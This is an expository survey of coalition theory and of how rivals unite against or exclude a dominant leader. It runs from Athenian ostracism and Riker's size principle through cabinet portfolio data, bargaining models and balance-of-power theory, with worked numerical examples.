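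Boehm's evidence shows that people can keep this up without a state or written law, but it is a poor guide to how often they succeed, because a group in which one man had taken control would no longer look egalitarian to a visiting anthropologist. These methods also depend on everyone knowing everyone else, so ridicule is much less effective against a politician whose supporters never meet his critics.

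Large societies can write the limit into law in advance. After Franklin Roosevelt won four presidential elections in a row, the United States adopted a constitutional amendment in 1951 that bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Under a term limit, the winner has to leave even if no rival volunteers to oppose them, and no one has to decide whether the winner was skilled or lucky. However, voters lose good leaders along with dangerous ones.

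A determined winner may be able to get around a term limit. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, when the Russian constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president, and he returned to the presidency in 2012. A limit on holding one office does little to weaken an actor whose power comes from personal ties. But an open attempt to abolish the limit can give opponents the kind of shared signal they need in Weingast's model. In October 2014 Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, asked parliament to change the constitution so that he could run again. His opponents had disliked many of his earlier acts, but this one gave them all a signal to act at the same time. Crowds stormed parliament on the day of the vote, and he resigned the next day.

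Athenian ostracism targeted individuals. Each year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it voted yes, citizens gathered in the marketplace about two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery with a name scratched on it. Plutarch says that the vote counted only if at least 6,000 people took part, though another ancient account seems to put the threshold at 6,000 votes against one man. The man with the most votes had to leave the city within ten days and stay away for ten years, but he kept his property and citizenship.

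This procedure removed most of the obstacles to joint action. The question came up every year, so nobody had to risk raising it. Nobody had to bring a charge or prove one. With thousands of sherds cast, the target would have struggled to find out who had written his name. Voters did not have to agree on who should replace him. They could also reverse a mistake fairly easily. The Athenians ostracised Aristides in about 482 BC, then recalled him two years later when the Persians invaded, and he commanded their troops at Plataea.

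Ancient writers and surviving sherds point to about a dozen ostracisms, beginning in 487 BC. The victims included Themistocles, who had led Athens to victory at Salamis, and Cimon, its leading general in the following decades. Both had won a great deal, but they also had organised enemies. Archaeologists found about 190 sherds with Themistocles' name in one well near the Acropolis, and only about 14 people had written them, so someone had evidently prepared ballots to hand out. Prepared ballots made it even easier for citizens to vote against him, but also let a well-organised faction influence where the votes went.

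Alcibiades took advantage of this in about 416 BC. He and Nicias were then the two leading politicians in Athens, and either might have lost an ostracism. According to Plutarch, a politician named Hyperbolus encouraged the vote because he hoped to profit when one of them had to leave. The two rivals secretly combined their followers, who all wrote down Hyperbolus's name, and he was ostracized instead.

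Both leaders had reason to make such a deal. Suppose that 6,500 citizens vote. Nicias has 2,500 followers, who intend to name Alcibiades, Alcibiades has 2,300, who intend to name Nicias, and the other 1,700 votes are scattered. Alcibiades would be exiled. If the two leaders join forces, Hyperbolus receives 4,800 votes and is exiled even if all the uncommitted voters name Alcibiades. Nicias was in less danger on these numbers, but he could not have known them beforehand, so he too had good reason to accept. Because the rule made it easy for many citizens to act together against a leading man, it also made it easy for two leading men to combine their followers against someone else.

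Later writers may have embellished the story. Plutarch wrote about five centuries afterward, and he knew of a version in which Alcibiades made his deal with a man named Phaeax instead of Nicias. Thucydides, who lived at the time, mentions that the Athenians ostracised Hyperbolus but says nothing of a bargain. He says they did it because Hyperbolus was a disgrace to the city and not because they feared his power, so he was clearly not the usual kind of target. The Athenians never ostracised anyone again, although nearly a century later the assembly still considered every year whether to hold an ostracism.

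## Riker's size principle and the exclusion of the strongest

Rivals who do not fear a leader may still prefer to win without that leader, because a large partner usually wants a large share of the winnings. William Riker based a theory on this kind of calculation in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). According to his size principle, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger."

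Riker's size principle requires a zero-sum contest among rational players who have full information and can make side payments. By rational he meant that players choose the larger payoff, and he thought that politicians want above all to win. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, notes that Riker did not think all politics was pure conflict, since people usually stay in a political system after losing a decision. But Riker thought elections and votes came close enough, because they divide people into winners and losers.

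### Why winners would expel surplus members

Riker took his mathematics from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. They gave every group of players S a value, v(S), which is the total that S can guarantee its members when everyone else combines against it. Let N be the set of all players and N\S the players outside S. Because the game is zero-sum,

v(S) = −v(N\S).

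In this kind of game, a coalition that everybody joins can't lose, but there is nobody left to win from. It therefore has nothing to share out, so v(N) = 0.

The value of a winning coalition must therefore fall to zero at some point as it grows from a bare majority to include everyone. It is also limited at every size. If a player who stands alone can always hold their loss to γ, a coalition of p players out of n can win at most (n − p)γ. Each new member leaves one fewer loser, so this maximum falls by γ.

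Riker considered three ways a winning coalition's value might change with its size. If the value falls with every member beyond a majority, the members do best with a bare majority. If it stays level for a while, a smaller coalition can divide the same prize among fewer people. If it rises at first, the coalition has reason to grow, but only until the value peaks.

A game with five equal players, in which any three can win, shows why a coalition would expel a member. The numbers come from Robert Butterworth, a political scientist who disputed the size principle in 1971.

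| Size of winning coalition | Its value | Each winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no losers |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −15 |

Suppose four players have formed a coalition and get 5 each. Any three of them can expel the fourth and get 10 each, while the fourth drops to −15.

### The dispute over the proof

Butterworth objected that the coalition would stay at four because the fourth player would compensate the other three for keeping it in. Expulsion would leave this player 20 units worse off, so it would do better to give the others 6 each. They would then have 11 each, more than the 10 each they would get as a coalition of three, and the fourth player would have −13 instead of −15.

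Riker replied that this deal gives three players 33 units between them, although under the game's rules a coalition of three can win only 30. The excess exposes a weakness in the deal. The fourth player loses 13 units and the fifth loses 20, but if they acted together they would lose only 30 in total. Both could then do better, for example by losing 12 and 18. Butterworth's deal therefore survives only as long as the fourth player does not defect to the fifth.

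*Hollow Victory* (Hardin 1976) shows that, in games between equal players, Riker's argument holds only if each member of a losing side does as badly as they would alone. Butterworth's example fails this condition because a single loser loses 20, while two losers lose only 15 each. Expelling the fourth player gives the fifth an ally, and each then loses less than they would alone. If two losers lost 20 each, a coalition of three would be worth 40, and its members could not improve on that by keeping a fourth who paid to stay. A leader can therefore gain by keeping a weak partner in the coalition on unfavourable terms if the partner would otherwise strengthen the opposition.

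Damiani recounts in *The Development of Positive Political Theory* that Kenneth Shepsle, a former student of Riker's, replied to both men in 1974 by pointing out that neither had defined what would make an outcome stable. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, coalitions of three, four or five players can all support a stable division. For instance, the fourth player can pay the others 5 each, which leaves them with the same 10 they would get without this player.

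Shepsle then tried a stricter test. One member of a coalition may threaten to leave another behind by forming a new coalition in which nobody does worse and the one who leaves does better. The original division of the gains survives only if the member who would be left behind can answer every such threat with a similar offer. In the five-player game, the only divisions that passed had a bare majority sharing the gains equally. Shepsle concluded that certain forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but "fail to keep them at that point". He thought bare majorities were likely only under further assumptions about what the members want and can do.

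Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a more general proof in an unpublished 1975 paper. They assumed that no group within a coalition will accept less than it could win by itself. In the five-player game, a four-player coalition has 20 units to share, but any three of its members could win 30 by themselves. Those three must therefore get at least 30, which leaves at most −10 for the fourth. This applies whichever member is left over, so the four together can get at most −40, and no division of the 20 units can meet the condition.

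The proof covers many games in which an extra member adds less than the average member's share. It also covers games in which a coalition either wins or loses, though in those games a surplus member may remain if they would do just as well outside. But it assumes that any three of the four partners can find each other and act together as soon as they would benefit. Real partners face many of the same obstacles as rivals trying to unite, and a leader who deals with each partner separately can make those obstacles worse.

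### A leader whose coalition has grown too large

A leader who keeps winning will attract followers until the coalition has more members than it needs. The size principle predicts that some members will then push others out to get a larger share. This is different from a counter-coalition, in which the losers unite. The members who push others out may be perfectly happy with the leader.

The leader can also keep winning afterwards. Suppose she heads 80 members in a chamber of 101, and her supporters expel 29 of their number. Her coalition of 51 still wins every vote, so the principle limits the size of a repeat winner's coalition but not how many contests it can win. But the opposition has grown from 21 members to 50, and one more defection would give it a majority. Shedding members can therefore make a counter-coalition easier to form, which is one reason leaders sometimes buy more support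 than they need.

Riker looked for evidence in American parties that had become too large. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party nearly disappeared, and almost every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republican Party. By the 1820s the Democratic-Republicans had split into factions, none with a majority. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, nearly everybody claimed to support him, and Riker thought this made Jackson's coalition almost worthless. He interpreted Jackson's quarrels in office, which historians had treated as trivial or embarrassing, as a way of driving out surplus members and reviving two-party competition.

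His other two American cases are similar. The Whig Party collapsed in the 1850s and left the Democrats without a serious national opponent. The Democrats then broke into factions, and the new Republican Party rose against them. After the Civil War the Republicans were dominant, and they divided at state and local level as Reconstruction, the federal government's remaking of the defeated South, ended. Riker also pointed to wartime alliances that broke up after victory, as in 1815 and 1945.

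Riker did not claim that any of these politicians knew the principle. He thought they saw that a party containing two opposed interests could satisfy neither, so they chose one and let the other leave. This plausibly explains why huge coalitions split, but it concerns policy more than the division of spoils. Slavery would have divided the Democrats of the 1850s even if there had been plenty of offices for everyone. Riker's choice of cases is also a problem, because a party that nearly everyone has joined can hardly grow, so any large change in its size will be a loss. To test the principle fairly, he would have needed to show that coalitions stop shrinking when they get close to a bare majority.

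### When nobody is sure of the count

Real leaders seldom know exactly who will vote with them. Riker allowed for this with an example of 101 players, in which two blocs have 48 loyal members each and five players are uncommitted. Each bloc needs three of the five to win, but Riker thought a leader who was unsure that all three would accept would do better to make offers to four or five.

To see why, suppose a hypothetical leader needs three more players, and each of the five uncommitted players accepts an offer 80% of the time, independently of the others. The leader has a 51% chance of getting at least three by approaching three players, 82% by approaching four, and 94% by approaching all five. If all five accept, the bloc wins with 53 votes instead of 51. Damiani objects that Riker never explains why the leader would not make better offers to only three players. If doubling the offer raised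 the chance of acceptance to 95%, three offers would succeed 86% of the time, so the better plan depends on how people respond to larger offers.

Riker concluded that coalitions will be larger when information is poor and closer to the minimum when it is good. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because anyone can blame an oversized coalition on uncertainty. He tried to avoid this problem by looking at coalitions so large that their leaders had to know they had votes to spare. If those leaders made no effort to shrink their coalitions, he said, the principle would be false.

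### What legislatures and cabinets look like

By that standard, the United States House of Representatives is a serious problem for the theory. Its members know roughly how many votes a bill will get, yet Hardin found that the size of its majorities overwhelmingly violates the principle. More than a fifth of its votes were nearly unanimous. Even in data that the political scientist David Koehler had used to defend Riker, Hardin estimated that the average majority was probably near 74%.

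Hardin's explanation was that the House does not usually play the kind of game Riker described. A road bill can benefit most districts, and a member can vote for a popular bill without taking anything from its other supporters. He doubted that either Riker's principle or Butterworth's alternative applied to large bodies.

Tests on smaller groups gave mixed results. Michael Leiserson found that the principle fitted the factions of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party. David Rohde applied it to the US Supreme Court, where justices who agree on a result must still agree on a written opinion. He found more five-member opinions than chance would predict in cases that posed no threat to the Court, and more unanimous and nearly unanimous opinions in cases that did. Hardin objected that Rohde had sorted the cases subjectively and that the unsorted figures did not support the principle.

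Cabinets should be a better test than roll calls, because the number of ministries is limited and every extra party wants some of them. Improta's *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (2023) classified 698 cabinets in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of cabinet | Share |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
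| Single-party majority | 16.5% |
| Single-party minority | 13.4% |
| Multi-party minority | 10.5% |

Oversized coalitions were slightly more common than minimal winning ones, and nearly a quarter of cabinets had no majority at all. Minority cabinets are especially hard for Riker's principle to explain, because the parties outside them have enough seats to take the ministries for themselves but do not. In Austria and Germany, minimal winning coalitions made up nearly 80% of cabinets, while Malta, Spain and Switzerland never had one.

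The principle does better among majority coalitions, 48% of which were minimal. Usually, far fewer than half of the possible majority coalitions are minimal. In a parliament with five parties, for example, there may be 16 possible majority coalitions, of which only four are minimal. So parties do seem to avoid unnecessary partners to some extent.

Improta found that oversized coalitions pulled further ahead of minimal ones in 1970–1989 and 2008–2021, both periods of economic trouble. This may be because parties that expect to be blamed for a recession want more partners to share the blame. A repeat winner whose victories bring unpopular duties may therefore find it easier to keep a large coalition together.

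### How the largest party can be shut out

The smallest possible majority sometimes leaves out the largest party. Suppose a parliament of 100 seats has five parties, A with 42 seats, B with 22, C with 17, D with 12 and E with 7, and a government needs 51. There are four minimal winning coalitions. A can govern with B, C or D alone, or B, C and D can govern without A, with exactly 51 seats. E is in none of these coalitions, so its seats give it no bargaining power. A looks very strong because it needs only one partner and can choose among three.

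Which coalition the parties prefer also depends on how they would divide the spoils. The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1961 that people expect a share in proportion to the resources they bring. Applied to cabinets, this became Gamson's law, under which each governing party gets ministries in proportion to the seats it contributes. B brings 22 of the 51 seats in BCD, so it would get 43% of the ministries. In a government with A, it would bring 22 of 64 seats and get 34%. C would get 33% in BCD and 29% with A, and D would get 24% and 22%.

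All three smaller parties therefore do better without A, even if they don't dislike it and aren't alarmed by its record. A's seats count against it because, under a fixed rule of proportional shares, it cannot accept less than its proportional share to attract partners. If the parties could bargain freely, A could offer D a little more than D's proportional share. The smaller parties also have to agree on a programme, which may be hard if A sits between them on policy. Such governments do form, however. In 2021 eight Israeli parties with little in common formed one without Likud, the largest party.

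BCD has exactly 51 seats, while the coalitions with A have 54, 59 or 64. All four are minimal winning coalitions because none can lose a member and still win, but Riker's principle favours the one with the fewest seats. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams had found that larger players tend to have more bargaining power if any minimal winning coalition may form, but less if only the smallest ones form. In *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* (1996), they examined every such game with up to six players and found that the disadvantage was weaker than they had thought. Size made little difference to a player's chances of getting into the smallest coalition. A's size is therefore an unusually large disadvantage in the five-party example.

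Jackson was once in the same position as party A. No candidate won a majority of electoral votes in the presidential election of 1824, so the House of Representatives chose the president early the next year. Each of the 24 states had one vote, and a candidate needed 13 to win. Riker counted the states each man had carried, which gave Jackson 11, John Quincy Adams 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 3 each. Jackson needed only one ally, but his three opponents had exactly 13 states between them.

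Going into the House vote, Adams had 9 states by Riker's count, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. Clay, whom the rules had excluded from the final ballot, supported Adams, which gave Adams exactly 13. Adams became president and made Clay his secretary of state. The result fits the size principle, though Jackson's rivals were already hostile to him and might have kept him out regardless of the numbers. Because Adams already had the largest bloc in the House, the final coalition did not exclude the strongest player there. Jackson defeated Adams in the next election, in 1828.

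### Whether ministries really follow seats

The argument for excluding A depends on Gamson's law being almost exactly true. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, examined 910 parties in 308 coalition governments in 16 democracies. The usual statistical method gives the line

share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.79 × share of the coalition's seats,

which accounts for about 89% of the variation. On this line, a party with less than about a third of the coalition's seats gets more than its proportional share, and a larger party gets less.

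Martin and Vanberg argue that this method is unsuitable, because one party's share cannot rise unless another's falls. In 46% of the governments, the shares predicted by the line added up to less than 95% of the ministries. They re-estimated the relationship using the ratios between partners' shares, and found that ministries follow seats less closely than earlier research had suggested. A party with 3.5 times as many seats as its only partner would get about 2.4 times as many ministries. The relationship also varied considerably from one government to another.

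The difference changes the result of the five-party example. On their average estimate, a party's share of ministries is proportional to its seats raised to the power of 0.712. The table compares the smaller parties' shares under this rule with their shares under exact proportionality.

| Party | Exact rule: with A | Exact rule: in BCD | New estimate: with A | New estimate: in BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
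| B | 34.4% | 43.1% | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| C | 28.8% | 33.3% | 34.4% | 33.5% |
| D | 22.2% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 26.2% |

B still prefers to exclude A, but C and D now do better by joining it. D starts to prefer joining A once the exponent falls below about 0.9. A large party can therefore protect itself from exclusion by regularly taking less than its share, and the cabinet data suggest that large parties in western Europe often do. A gives up very little this way. In a government with D, it would have about 71% of the ministries instead of 78%, and it would have none if the others excluded it.

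Leaders elsewhere seem less generous. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, point out that researchers have repeatedly tested Gamson's law on the same 14 western European countries. They added 476 coalition cabinets from 57 other democracies since 1946, 285 from Europe between the world wars, and 111 from Indian states. In all three new groups, the prime minister's party got more ministries than its seats would predict, and the bonus was largest in interwar Europe. The party got about its fair share or less only in the usual 14 countries.

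A bonus for the prime minister's party makes it more attractive to leave out the largest party. If A leads a government with D, the whole bonus comes out of D's share, whereas if B leads a government with C and D, it comes out of both their shares. Under the new estimate in the table, D would prefer BCD again if the bonus were more than about six percentage points and came equally from C and D. So a repeat winner with the same number of seats may risk exclusion in one country but not in another, depending on how large a bonus prime ministers' parties customarily take.

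Both studies cover only the governments that formed, so they show how partners divided the ministries but not whether parties turned down a larger partner because they expected a smaller share. Experiments can come closer to answering that question, because researchers control what each player brings to a coalition and can watch every offer.

### Experiments with three players

The simplest case has three players of unequal strength, any two of whom can beat the third. The sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of such groups in 1956. He assumed that people want to control as many of the others as possible, and that the stronger member of a partnership controls the weaker. Suppose the players, labelled by their strengths, are 4, 3 and 2. Player 3 will want to join player 2, because it would then control its partner and could defeat player 4 as well, whereas player 4 would control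 it if they joined. Players 4 and 2 have no preference, because player 4 would control either partner and either partner would control player 2. Caplow therefore expected player 2 to be in the winning pair, with either of the others as its partner.

W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with 30 groups of three male students. The students raced counters along a board, each moving the number on the die multiplied by his own strength. They all moved on the same throw, so the strongest player was certain to win unless the other two formed an alliance. Allies combined their strengths and agreed how to split a prize of 100 points. The game was simple enough for Vinacke and Gullickson to use a similar one with seven-year-olds in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (1963).

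Each group played three games with each of six sets of strengths, for a total of 90 games per set. When the strengths were 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied in 59 games, the strongest and weakest in 20, and the two strongest in 9, while no alliance formed in the other 2. When the strengths were 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players allied in 64 games. When one player was stronger than the other two combined, an alliance could not change the result, and players formed none in about two-thirds of the games.

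Player 2 was in the winning pair in 79 of the 90 games, as Caplow had predicted, but it preferred player 3 to player 4 more strongly than his theory could explain. Gamson's proportional rule explains this preference, because player 2 would expect 40% of the prize with player 3 but only 33% with player 4, and player 3 would expect 60% with player 2 but only 43% with player 4.

This result is odd because the players' strengths should not have mattered. Any pair was certain to win, so player 4 had nothing to offer that player 2 did not, and could have accepted an equal split. Players who saw this would have formed the three pairs equally often. The students instead treated the strongest player as a partner who would demand a larger share, or perhaps as a dangerous one. A politician with a reputation for winning may have the same difficulty finding partners, even when that reputation gives them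 no advantage in the current contest.

Later experiments did not settle how common this behaviour is. Kline found two conflicting sets of results in the research. In one, the two weaker players united and divided the prize in proportion to their strengths. In the other, all three pairs formed equally often and split the prize evenly. He argued that three incidental features of the experiments, including unequal status among the players, could have produced these results.

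Preston found that players made the opposite choice. He used a similar race with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, but players could break their alliances during the game, and did so in many games. Most players began by allying with the stronger of their two opponents, although those who chose the weaker one scored higher. Players with a competitive outlook kept choosing the stronger opponent, while those with a cooperative outlook gradually moved towards weaker partners. Neither group learned to choose the weaker opponent to a significant degree, so the strongest player often had willing partners who would have done better by allying with each other.

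## Whether a counter-coalition can hold together

A counter-coalition has to withstand its target's offers to its members. In the five-party parliament, A has 42 seats, B 22, C 17, D 12 and E 7, and 51 make a majority. B, C and D can govern without A, but A can govern with any one of them. Sharing ministries in proportion to seats gave B, C and D a reason to leave A out. Suppose instead that the parties can divide a prize of 100 units however they like and change partners whenever somebody offers them more.

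### No division is safe from a better offer

Game theorists use the core to test whether a division can last. The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Call the parties' shares a, b, c, d and e. They add up to 100, and none is negative, because a party can always stay out and get nothing. Four steps show that the core is empty:

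1. A and B could take all 100 units by themselves, so a + b must equal 100, and C, D and E get nothing.
2. A and C could also take all 100, so a + c must equal 100, and B gets nothing.
3. B, C and D therefore have nothing between them.
4. But B, C and D could take all 100 by themselves, so they can improve on this division too.

A better offer can break up any government in this parliament. Suppose B, C and D govern and take 34, 33 and 33. A offers D 40 and keeps 60, so both gain. B then offers to govern with A for only 30, which raises A's share to 70. C and D now have nothing, so they offer B 40 and take 30 each. The original government returns with slightly different shares, and A can start again by making C an offer.

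When the core is empty, no division of the spoils will hold a counter-coalition together by itself. The members need some other reason to stay, such as a shared programme or a fear of what A would do in office. A's own coalitions have the same weakness, so skill at making offers helps A to break up governments more than it helps A to keep one. Governments can still last for a while, because negotiations take time and a party that changes sides too often may run out of partners.

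A's position would be far stronger if one of the smaller parties could not join the other two. Suppose D's voters would never forgive it for governing with B and C. Every possible majority then includes A, and the only division in the core gives A all 100 units. B, C and D must compete to be A's partner, and each can offer to take less than the others until they are left with nothing. Real parties would insist on getting something, but the example shows how much B, C and D gain from being able to combine, even if they never do.

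### What each party can charge

Although no division is safe, competition still limits what each party can ask for. Suppose each party demands a share of the prize in return for its support. The demands settle when no party can raise its own without being left out of every government. In the five-party example, A then demands two-thirds of the prize, while B, C and D each demand one-third and E demands nothing.

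If A asked for 75 of the 100 units, its partner would get only 25. B, C and D could get 33 each without A, so they would exclude it. If A asked for 60, its partner would get 40, so B, C and D would compete for the place and A could ask for more. D can't ask for 40, because A would choose B or C instead, and a government of B, C and D would need 107 units to meet all three demands.

With these demands, B, C and D each expect a third, whether they govern together or one of them governs with A. They therefore have no reason to prefer either excluding or including A. D can demand as much as B despite having ten fewer seats, because A needs only one partner and can choose either. This removes the disadvantage A has under proportional sharing.

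The smaller parties still have a reason to make a pact. If each of the four minimal winning coalitions formed equally often, A would be in three and average 50 units, while B, C and D would each be in two and average about 17. A binding pact to govern together would give each of them 33 every time, twice as much.

The difficulty is keeping the pact together. A gets nothing if the pact holds, so it would give up nearly the whole prize to break it. D already has 33 units and A can offer it nearly 100, so the pact would need a penalty of about 67 units to be sure of keeping D. Few political agreements carry a penalty that large. But D should be wary of A's offer, because once D has left the pact, B can offer to join A for a smaller share.

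### How often each party is decisive

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure a voter's power. In their model, parties join a coalition one at a time, in a random order, until it has a majority. The party whose seats complete the majority is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

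Five parties can join a coalition in 120 orders. E is never pivotal, because its seven seats never turn a losing group into a winning one, so only the order of the other four matters. If A comes first among them, the next party completes the majority. If A comes second or third, A completes it. If A comes last, the other three already have a majority with 51 seats. A is therefore pivotal in half of the orders, and B, C and D share the other half equally.

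| Party | Seats | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 1/2 |
| B | 22 | 1/6 |
| C | 17 | 1/6 |
| D | 12 | 1/6 |
| E | 7 | 0 |

The index measures how useful a party's votes are under the voting rule if every order is equally likely. It leaves out policy, friendship, past betrayals and talent, so it cannot predict which government will form. For a repeat winner, it is mainly useful as a baseline. If A were in every government and took 80% of the ministries year after year, its seats alone would not explain that.

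Small changes in seats can also have large effects. Suppose A wins two seats from B, so that A has 44 and B has 20. A and E now have 51 seats together, while B, C and D have only 49. A counter-coalition now needs all four of the other parties, and A can break it by winning over any one of them. A's index rises from 50% to 60%, and the competitive price of its support rises from 67 units to 75. The other parties might not be alarmed by a gain of two seats, especially E, which gets some bargaining power from the change.

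### Who makes the offers

So far any party could make an offer at any time, but most legislatures have rules about who may make a proposal and how members vote on it. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) built such rules into a model of how a majority divides a prize.

In the simplest version, three members with one vote each must divide the prize. A lottery picks one of them to propose a division, and the others can only accept or reject it. If two of the three vote in favour, the game ends. Otherwise the lottery picks a proposer again, and the delay may reduce the prize's value.

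A member who rejects a proposal faces the same lottery as everyone else and so receives a third of the prize on average. If delay doesn't shrink the prize, the proposer has to offer one other member a third, can offer the remaining member nothing, and keeps two-thirds. If each delay destroys a tenth of the prize, waiting is worth 30% of it, so the proposer can offer that much and keep 70%. The notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* extend the calculation to larger bodies. In a chamber of 101, the proposer would give 50 members about 1% each and keep slightly more than half.

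The proposer has no more votes than anyone else, so the whole advantage comes from controlling the proposal. That advantage is far larger if the same member always proposes. Let x be what each of the other two can expect if a proposal fails. The permanent proposer needs to offer x to only one of them, so each has an even chance of getting x or nothing, which averages x/2. That average is also what each can expect after a rejection, so x = x/2, and x must be zero. The permanent proposer therefore keeps nearly everything.

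Between these extremes, the other two members can partly protect themselves by leaving the favoured member out when it is their turn to propose. Suppose the favoured member, A, proposes with probability p, the other two share the remaining chance equally, and delay does no damage. When p is a half or more, the other two always choose each other as partners, and A's average share is p ÷ (2 − p).

| Chance that A proposes | What A keeps when it proposes | A's average share |
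|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 9/10 | 91% | 82% |
| Always | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A member who proposes half the time does no better on average than one who proposes a third of the time, because the others exclude it whenever they can. If it proposes more than half the time, exclusion no longer offsets the advantage. The others don't need to be alarmed or organised to do this, because a member who expects to do well in later rounds will not accept a small share now, so proposers look for a partner who will accept less.

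This result depends on each member ignoring what happened in earlier rounds. If five or more patient members remember how others behaved, and punish anyone who makes or votes for a greedy proposal, they can sustain almost any division, including an equal one. As with Weingast's rule for resisting a ruler, this works only if everyone agrees on what deserves punishment.

The rules on amendments also matter. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had people play the game in a laboratory under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, and an open rule, which allows them. The open rule produced more equal divisions and longer delays, while players under the closed rule moved towards minimal winning coalitions. Proposers got more than their partners under both rules, as in the model, but the results differed considerably from its exact predictions.

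The right to decide what gets voted on may therefore help a repeat winner more than several extra votes would. A party leader whom the head of state always asks first to form a government and a committee chair who decides which bills reach the floor both have this advantage. Rivals who can't agree on an alternative government may still agree to rotate the chair or open bills to amendment. Those reforms need a majority only once, and they weaken any leader who depends on controlling proposals.

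### When losing means elimination

The calculation changes if losers may be killed, exiled or conquered instead of returning for the next round. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a theory of such contests in 2008, meant for governments without strong institutions, where no outside authority can enforce a promise.

In their model, each person has a fixed amount of political power, and a ruling coalition divides society's resources among its members in proportion to their power. Anyone it expels loses everything and cannot return. A ruling coalition must have enough power to defeat any rival coalition. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no part of it could break away and become the new ruling coalition.

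Starting with the smallest groups keeps the definition from being circular. One person is self-enforcing, since there is nobody to break away. Two people of unequal power are not, because the stronger will expel the weaker. Three people of unequal power are self-enforcing as long as none of them outweighs the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so refuses to take part.

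Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and a coalition needs more than half of the total of 22. The table shows what would happen to each coalition with a majority.

| Coalition | Its power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | 10 expels its partner |
| 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | 10 expels both partners |
| All four | 22 | 3, 4 and 5 expel 10 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Nobody can safely expel anyone |

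The three weaker players therefore combine and remove the strongest. Player 10 can promise any of them a generous share, but each knows that player 10 would outweigh its partner once the others were gone. The three are safe with one another because expelling one would leave another vulnerable to expulsion, so self-interest can hold them together even if they do not like or trust each other.

This theory predicts a single outcome for almost any set of powers, whereas in the parliament a better offer could upset any division. Acemoglu and his colleagues showed that their ruling coalition is in the core of a related game in which players cannot transfer gains to each other. That restriction explains the difference. In the parliament, A could break up a government by handing over part of its own share, but player 10 cannot do this because nobody believes it would hand over what it promised.

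The coalition is also fragile because it depends on even its weakest member, player 3, which contributes only a quarter of its power. If player 3 is eliminated first, perhaps by an assassin or because it believed a false promise, players 4 and 5 have a combined power of only nine, so player 10 wins outright and can expel both.

Three weaker players will not always combine either, even if they outweigh the strongest. Suppose the powers are 2, 3, 6 and 10. The three weaker players have 11 units between them, enough to remove player 10. But player 6 would then outweigh the other two and could expel them both, so players 2 and 3 prefer to keep player 10 as protection. Player 6 will not help player 10 expel them, because player 10 could then expel player 6. All four therefore stay. A leader in this position is safer with one dominant rival than with several rivals of similar strength.

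After Stalin's death in March 1953, the other Soviet leaders feared Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the security police, so they joined together to arrest him in June and had him shot in December. Their coalition then broke up. Nikita Khrushchev helped to remove Georgy Malenkov as premier in 1955, and in 1957 he drove Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich out of the leadership. The case supports the idea that rivals will unite to remove the strongest player more than the idea that those who remain will then be safe. One possible reason is that the men who lost in 1957 were not killed, so a politician who supported one expulsion no longer risked being killed in the next.

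Leaders who see this danger will want subordinates who cannot unite against them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to survive palace coups, the breakdown of their own support coalitions, protests and revolutions. It links these threats to several common practices, including appointing loyalists to jobs that require competence. Less competent officials govern worse, so a ruler who relies on them gives up some performance for safety.

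### Which states survive

Governments also have to think about what happens after a victory. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first, and that they consider the contests that would follow before they join an alliance or a war. It distinguishes system stability, in which no state's existence is in danger, from resource stability, in which no state is in danger of losing any of its resources. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) concludes that both kinds are possible.

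To survive in this theory, a state must above all be essential, meaning that it can turn at least one losing alliance into a winning one. Suppose the five parties are states, with their seats as military strength. A, B, C and D are all essential, but E is not, so the others can divide its territory without losing a useful partner. A small state may therefore be safer than a slightly larger one if the balance among the others makes its help decisive.

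An essential state may still have to give something up to survive. Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units, and the two smaller ones prepare to attack the largest. Together they have 60 units to its 40 and could destroy it. The largest state can save itself by ceding 15 units to the state with 35, which leaves the three with 25, 50 and 25.

The state that received the territory now has exactly half of all resources, so the other two together can match it but not defeat it. It would like to take more, but any further gain would give it preponderance, so its former ally must now defend the state they were about to attack. The threatened state loses 15 units instead of 40. Getting the same protection by ceding territory to the state with 25 units would have required a transfer of 25, so the threatened state chooses the stronger of its two attackers.

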